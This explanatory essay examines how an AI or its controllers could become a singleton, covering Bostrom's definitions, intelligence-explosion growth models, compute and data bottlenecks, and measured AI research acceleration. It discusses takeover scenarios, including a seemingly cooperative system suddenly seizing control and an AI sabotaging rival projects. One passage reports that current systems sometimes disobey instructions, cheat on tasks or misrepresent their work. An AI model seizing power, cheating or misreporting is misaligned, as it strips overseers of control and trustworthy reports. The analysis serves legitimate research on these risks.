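# The AI singleton: how one system could come to dominate, and how collective action might prevent it

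## What is a singleton, and when would an AI be one?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level and nobody can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The term appears mostly in writing about the long-term future and artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect that a sufficiently advanced AI, or the people controlling it, could take control of the world and keep it. No singleton has existed in recorded history. Researchers disagree about how likely one is and whether a good one would be worth having, and those who want to prevent one disagree about how to do so.

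In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both are abilities, so the agency has them even when it doesn't use them. For example, it might seldom need to crush a rival, or it might let local councils set tax rates that it could set itself.

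Whether something is a singleton also depends on the size of its domain. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to threaten it. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

### Basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that some experts set the bar for ASI higher, at more than the combined intelligence of humanity. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Compute is the hardware that trains and runs AI systems, mostly specialised chips in data centres.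 A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them.

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, proposed a stricter test, under which an agent has such an advantage when it can effectively counter every move its opponents could make. Whether a lead is decisive always depends on the opposition. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

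The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers, human or AI, remain strong enough to check one another. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside pressures stop AI systems short of a decisive strategic advantage, but a shift in power could still produce a singleton later. In his "ecosystem" scenario, AI stops improving before any system can reach such an advantage, leaving a web of interdependent systems that nobody can switch off, much as nobody can now switch off the power grid. People would have to keep working to preserve the multipolar world, whereas in the ecosystem the technical limit would itself prevent a singleton.

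### Monopolies, hegemons and world governments

A monopoly dominates a market. A company that sold nearly all the world's AI services would be immensely rich, but it would still depend on courts to enforce its contracts and police to guard its data centres, and a government could tax it, split it up or seize it. It would have neither of Bostrom's powers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of decisive strategic advantage hosted by KatjaGrace (2014). He thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources, unless AI capabilities jumped quickly and took everyone by surprise. The company would become a singleton when no state could enforce a law against it, whatever its market share.

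A hegemon is the strongest state in a system of states. Other states have to take it into account, but it does not govern them, and it can lose its place. A singleton would end the cycle in which large powers rise and fall and systems swing between more and less centralisation. In *Changes and Cycles in the Scale of Settlements and Polities*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues describe this cycle in all systems of interacting polities, from chiefdoms to modern states.

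The United States in 1946 was a hegemon but far from a singleton. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union built its own in 1949. Experts and officials regularly compare that period with the possible arrival of superintelligence, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the nuclear monopoly as a real opportunity to create a singleton, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, before the Soviet Union could catch up. But the United States did not prevent the Soviet bomb, and it did not set taxes or borders inside the Soviet Union.

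It is harder to say whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and chose not to use it. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion thought that an attack with the first few bombs, followed by rapid resupply, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that American bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and that the loss of a few cities might have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The reply seems stronger, because a country that can destroy cities may still be far from able to rule the survivors. The EA Forum's definition also distinguishes domination from the threat of destruction.

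World government comes closest to the idea of a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as "all humankind united under one common political authority". Some world governments would not be singletons. A federation whose members kept their own armies, for example, might have formal authority over everyone but be unable to stop a large member from leaving. And many singletons would not be governments in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine and a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. He also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all come to hold the same fundamental values, or one in which a single self-enforcing moral code has spread everywhere. In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent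 powers may be unable to solve.

A democratic world republic would be a singleton if it could defeat any secession or coup. It would still be one if voters threw out the governing party, because the republic itself would remain supreme. It could also contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as liberal democracies do now. A world dictatorship would qualify on the same terms, but if the dictator's generals could overthrow him and continue the regime under someone else, the singleton would be the regime rather than the dictator.

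### One AI, many copies

Bostrom also imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life. It would enforce certain background conditions, for instance by guaranteeing security, and leave everything else alone. Such a machine is a singleton if it could do more than it does. Sebastian Hagen, a participant in KatjaGrace's discussion, described an AI that would intervene in human affairs only when someone was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Even this limited role would require overwhelming strength. Hagen argued that if a secret project were building a dangerous rival, the AI could sabotage the project or contain the rival after its release, and that with enough of a head start in hardware it could do so without attacking any humans.

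Another participant wanted to extend the term to a system that could hold back harmful evolutionary pressures and do nothing else. Christiano answered that he was not sure what such a singleton would mean. The system would not meet Bostrom's definition, because it would not control taxes or territory and would need much broader abilities to defend itself against every possible attacker.

Whether AI systems form a singleton depends more on how they behave than on how many there are. A single model can run as a million copies at once. If all the copies pursue the same goals and act on a common plan, they can form a singleton, just as the many officials of a state form one government. If each copy works for a different owner, or puts its own survival ahead of that of the others, they are separate parties, however similar their code. The field usually pictures advanced AI as a single mind, and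 *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) criticises it for this: developers compete to build one maximally powerful model, benchmarks score models one at a time, and most alignment research deals with one superintelligent system facing humanity.

Physics and the limits of distributed computer systems make it harder for copies of an AI to act as one. Takahashi notes that signals cannot travel faster than light, so an agent spread over a large area must either react more slowly than a compact one or let its distant parts decide for themselves. He also cites two theorems about distributed systems. Under the first, when networked computers hold copies of the same information, the system can guarantee at most two of three properties: that every copy agrees, that every request gets an answer, and that the system keeps working when connections fail. Under the second, the failure of a single process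 can prevent the rest from reaching agreement in a finite time. Takahashi grants that engineers can often get around both problems if the system has time to wait. The limits therefore matter most in fast conflicts, where a delay could be fatal, and are a weak obstacle to an AI that already holds power and has time to coordinate.

### Rule by an AI and rule through one

The phrase "AI singleton" covers two different situations. In one, an AI rules by its own goals and no human can overrule it. In the other, the singleton is a government, a company or a small group that rules through an obedient AI that no rival can defeat.

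Amadori and colleagues found this division in what experts say about the future of AI. Those who hold what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume its operators will be able to control it. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and extent of progress but think humanity is not on track to learn how to control ASI in time, so it will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. These two camps disagree mainly on the technical question of whether anyone will know how to control a superintelligent system when it arrives. A third camp, the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others.

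How to prevent a singleton depends on whether the danger is an AI seizing power for itself or people seizing power with an AI. Better alignment makes the first less likely. It does nothing to stop the second, and may help the people involved, because an obedient system is more useful to them than an unreliable one. The remedies against ambitious people are mostly political. Courts, legislatures and rival states can watch, bargain with or threaten them. These remedies have worked in the past partly because rulers need the cooperation of many others. KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world when only it had nuclear weapons, a small group inside the country would have found that hard. An AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that difficulty.

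The two dangers also give the competitors different reasons to act. If an uncontrolled AI is the likely result, the leader loses along with everyone else, so all of them have an interest in stopping. If control is likely to succeed, the leader stands to dominate the world, and only the others have reason to object. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control will therefore see an advantage in winning the race, even if a more doubtful government reads the same evidence as a threat to everyone.

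People who rule through an AI can also lose control to it. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of ways this could happen. At one extreme, a system that had seemed cooperative suddenly takes over. At the other, AI systems slowly replace humans in one economic, political or social function after another, and there might be no clear date when humans lost control. A practical test is whether humans could still reverse a decision if the system tried to carry it out anyway.

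### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no deadline and does not depend on AI, so a peaceful world federation formed in ten thousand years would confirm it.

Bostrom's main argument is that humans have lived in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have more recently added regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it ends in one unit. He also thought that support for a singleton might grow if global coordination problems became more pressing, and noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) repeated the historical argument more cautiously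 and called a singleton "one possibility".

Political scientists have measured the trend. A plain count of states gives a village-sized republic the same weight as an empire, so they use an "effective number", which political science also applies to parties in a parliament. One takes each state's share of the world's area or population, squares the shares, adds them up and divides one by the total:

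N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Ten equal states have an effective number of 10, but one state with 90 per cent of the world and ten with 1 per cent each have an effective number of about 1.2. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* reports that the effective number fell over 5,000 years from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. That is a halving roughly every 330 years by area and every 800 years by population. The study extrapolates to a single world polity around the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) puts the date at about 3700 by area and 5000 by population, and at 4600 when it combines these trends with estimates from the size of the largest state.

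This supports Bostrom's premise, but Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions". The variation around the trend is wide, a century has often been enough to change the number and size of states thoroughly, and they expect similar reversals in future. The past two centuries look like such a reversal, at least by a simple count of states. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, counts 36 sovereign states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members today.

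Papanikos also explains the increase in a way that conflicts with Bostrom's extrapolation. In his model, a population forms its own state when the benefits of self-government exceed the costs. Development lowers the costs because richer and better educated societies can more easily fund and run a state. It also raises the benefits because their citizens care more about representation and rights. When he adds an index of income, literacy and human rights to his statistical model, the passage of time no longer explains the growth in the number of states. A separate acceleration after 1960 remains, which he links to decolonisation. He acknowledges that the study cannot establish cause and effect with only 21 observations, one per decade, but it does show that progress need not push societies towards political merger.

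Even a steady trend towards fewer and larger states might not end in a single one. Two or three surviving powers might each be strong enough to resist absorption, and nothing in the history of conquest and merger shows that they would fail. International institutions are also weak evidence, because states can cooperate closely while each keeps the power to leave. We also cannot tell from the trend whether a singleton would be a republic or a tyranny, human or machine. Bostrom himself noted that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton to form and might make it permanently stable, while cryptography could make a strongly centralised one harder to establish.

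The dates are also far too late to inform current decisions about AI, since a projection to the year 4000 is little help in judging whether a laboratory or a state could dominate the world within a few decades. Bostrom separately argued, without relying on a historical trend, that one agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. How plausible this is depends first on how suddenly AI could improve.

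## How could self-improvement make AI progress explode?

AI could improve very suddenly if it took over the work of improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument assumes the process can repeat, with each AI building a successor that is better at AI research than itself. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

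Repeated self-improvement can produce an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first round makes a system 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. However many rounds follow, the total gain is only about 21 per cent.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

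Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is high, a lot of work produces little improvement. As long as people do the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as a project can hire and train them. Once the AI does most of it, optimisation power grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stayed constant, intelligence would grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance fell, each doubling would take less time than the last. If it rose faster than intelligence, progress would slow even as the AI became smarter.

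Early writers expected self-improvement to be very quick. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's premise that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in weeks or less. These early writers had little data on how hard AI would be to improve. Economists have since built models with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

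### The growth model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term intelligence explosion for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its many authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into AI, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

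In their model, A stands for the quality of the software, E for the amount of research labour, and dA/dt for the speed at which quality rises:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is below 1, they get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

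growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

This is close to Bostrom's ratio, with research effort on top and the growing difficulty of finding ideas underneath.

Full automation changes the model because research labour then depends on the software. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. An improvement might instead make each AI researcher more capable. In that case Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Either way E equals A multiplied by some constant k, and substituting kA for E gives:

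growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. The same doubling also makes further percentage gains 2^β times as hard. Researchers summarise these two effects with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, output rises faster than difficulty and progress accelerates. Progress continues at the same pace when r is exactly 1 and slows when r is below 1.

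Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

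| Doublings of software quality | Length of the latest doubling | Time since full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The 17 months begin only once AI does all the research, and the example leaves out shortages of compute and data.

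It also leaves out any immediate jump, possibly a large one, when AI researchers replace human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one test of research skill, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human up to a working day. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

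A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. Economists usually cap λ at 1 because people working in parallel get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up would still happen, but it would take about 23 months rather than 17. The most important question is whether r exceeds 1, and the data do not settle this.

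The estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied past progress in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with that probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. If r were 0.73 and β about 1, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, and progress would gradually slow after full automation.

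The true value could also lie outside the range of these estimates. The data come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who published in a subfield, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have mostly tested the model against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows as quickly as an intelligence explosion would require.

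### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Taken literally, the worked example reaches infinity in about 19 months, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, that it never crosses. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, but a model can describe a long stretch of growth well even if it becomes inaccurate before the end.

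Ord writes the standard model as dA/dt = c × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 in the example. Whenever p is above 1, A grows faster than exponentially and reaches a vertical asymptote. But Ord points out that other equations can give faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. If the speed of progress were A × log(A), for instance, A would grow as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date.

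The standard equation also assumes that improvements feed back into research continuously. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite in that time. For a vertical asymptote, the generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If the first round takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they all fit into four years. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even though the rounds keep getting shorter.

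Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and new chipmaking technology can take decades. In the path he sketches, progress is exponential while humans do the research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each generation brings the same percentage gain. Later it levels off as the software approaches the limits of the hardware, the training data or intelligence itself. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth could stay faster than exponential after generation time reached its floor, though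 still without an asymptote.

This path could still transform the world. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. The breakthrough Bostrom describes, which lets one agency pull ahead of all others, requires only that progress stay fast for long enough. Ruling out a mathematical singularity therefore does little to rule out a singleton.

In most of these models, A stands for efficiency, so the number of AI workers explodes rather than their intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, not just more efficient. But he warns that efficiency could rise enormously without the systems becoming good at everything. Current training methods work best where a computer can check the answers, and unlimited compute might not fix their weaknesses elsewhere.

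### What could slow the loop

**Diminishing returns.** Ideas have become harder to find in many fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to dispute the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the arguments of Good's successors, including Bostrom, fall well short. These arguments depend on rapid growth continuing for a long time, while experience suggests that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process and that physical limits eventually constrain growth. He adds that decades of exponential growth in computing power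 have brought only roughly linear gains in abilities such as playing chess.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. When a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The difficulty of finding ideas doesn't refute the growth model either, because the model already includes it as β. The model also includes a research workforce that grows along with the technology, which no earlier field has had. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. Good's argument gives no reason to expect r to be above 1, and the estimates that might supply one come from a short period with imperfect data.

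**Compute.** AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and in a software-only explosion their number multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or by running small ones and extrapolating. When it is below 1, they eventually have to wait for available chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

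Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. They then repeated the analysis assuming that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

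So the same data support an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models. The data cannot settle whether they do, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because they had this ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

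More recent information from Anthropic gives some support to those who expect an explosion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. If the best models need not grow quickly, researchers can keep running experiments near their size. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the algorithmic progress he describes took place while companies were adding chips.

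The same chips are also used for several purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training new models, and a shortage of any one could hold back progress. If a company with a fixed stock of chips runs more AI researchers, it has less compute left for their experiments.

**Data.** Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of that text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can change code, run it and measure the result. In biology, the feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments.

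Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated how much intelligence helps when each idea needs a test. His agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses, and the more intelligent ones choose better hypotheses but cannot make a test go faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. He also shows that one agent's advantage over another can never exceed the ratio of their intelligence scores. These results depend on his assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but a clever researcher can often design a quicker one or learn more from each. Luuk accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital work, so his argument for a limit applies more to how quickly an advanced AI could invent new physical technology than to how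 quickly it could improve its own software.

**Tasks that are hard to automate.** If AI does nearly all of the research but humans still have to do the rest, the human part can hold everything back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the greatest possible research capacity with unlimited compute:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−s))

Here L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s, which is below 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With s at 0.5, capacity can rise at most fourfold when half the tasks are automated, a hundredfold at 90 per cent and ten thousandfold at 99 per cent. If no task can make up for another (s = 0), automating 90 per cent allows at most a tenfold gain. The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter a great deal, and nobody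 yet knows which they will be. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation still leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware.

**Long training runs.** A frontier training run can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with the later stages of the worked example, where software quality doubles in two weeks. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, making training more efficient, or making a much larger advance with each run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve. Training time is the most concrete example of Ord's floor on generation time, and he suggests that laboratories might have to report how long each round of improvement takes.

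### How much AI research AI already does

AI now does much of the routine work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The publication also includes data on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it allocates compute.

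Writing code is only part of research, so faster coding need not speed up progress by the same factor. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher who studies AI productivity, one participant observed that quicker coding lets a team test more ideas but does not make good ideas more common. If people spent half their time on work other than coding, and each result still required the same amount of that work, even instantaneous coding could at most double their output.

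There is more direct evidence that AI is getting better at the rest of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce published research results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost completely mastered that test fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that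 experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Researchers disagree about how much faster staff must work to double the overall pace of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain really meant that staff worked four times as fast, they would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that five times would be enough. A model from the AI Futures Project suggests about eight. These numbers differ largely because people disagree about how much compute limits research, which is also the question behind the dispute over σ.

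The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, spent eleven weeks examining benchmark results, compute, staffing and surveys at the company, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate on the main benchmark index as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

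METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

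Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch's index of model capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Around then, companies began to build models that reason step by step and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's comparison period starts just before that date, so the doubling it found comes on top of most of the earlier acceleration. A new training method, rather than AI researchers, may still explain more of the recent change than METR thinks.

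Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that r is above 1. AI assistance could instead double the pace of research once and leave it there, and a single measurement of the pace cannot distinguish this from the first stage of an explosion. Ord argues that the outcome depends on returns over the whole process, so measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

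Open-ended research is harder to assess. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive. They add that people still have to intervene because today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and cannot complete some tasks.

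AI can speed up research considerably by doing the well-defined parts, but the growth model's threshold for r applies to full automation, which includes finding new methods. It is hard to judge how long full automation will take, especially because the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Based on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, they tentatively expect it to handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

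Better estimates of r would require companies to reveal how they divide their research spending between human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Even a reliable estimate above 1 would not show that a singleton was coming, because several developers might accelerate together.

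## When does a lead in AI become control of the world?

Even if several developers accelerate together, one of them will usually be ahead. To dominate the world, that developer would have to turn its lead in time into a large lead in capability, and then turn that capability into power over everyone who resists. People often treat these as a single step when they argue about AI. The first step depends on how fast progress accelerates and how quickly rivals can copy it, while the second depends on how well rivals can defend themselves, including with nuclear weapons.

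### From months ahead to many times more capable

Bostrom compared the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. According to Katja Grace's summary of his argument, leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts days, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before any other starts. If it lasts decades, a lead of a few months hardly matters, and several projects go through the takeoff together. If its length is somewhere in between, a second project may start its takeoff before the first has finished, but if progress is accelerating, the second can still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence.

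The growth model gives an idea of how far. The following calculation is an illustration and not a published estimate. Suppose the leader follows the model's worked example, in which each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last. A rival with the same number of chips follows the same curve d months later. The leader's software is then better than the rival's by this factor:

ratio = ((T − t + d) / (T − t))^(1/0.39)

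Here t is the number of months since the leader fully automated its research, and T is the time at which the model's curve would reach infinity, about 19 months.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 4.4 times |
| 15 | 1.8 times | 6 times | 13 times |
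| 17 | 2.8 times | 17 times | 47 times |

The first row is calculated as if the rival were already on the curve, though it has yet to automate its own research. With a delay of four months, the leader's advantage grows from 1.6 times to 17 times, even though the rival stays four months behind. Under plain exponential growth, with a doubling every 4.5 months, the advantage would stay at about 1.9 times. If the returns to research effort were below 1, it would shrink.

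A ratio of 17 means the leader can run 17 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. A rival with 17 times as many chips could match that workforce, so a lead in hardware can offset a lead in software.

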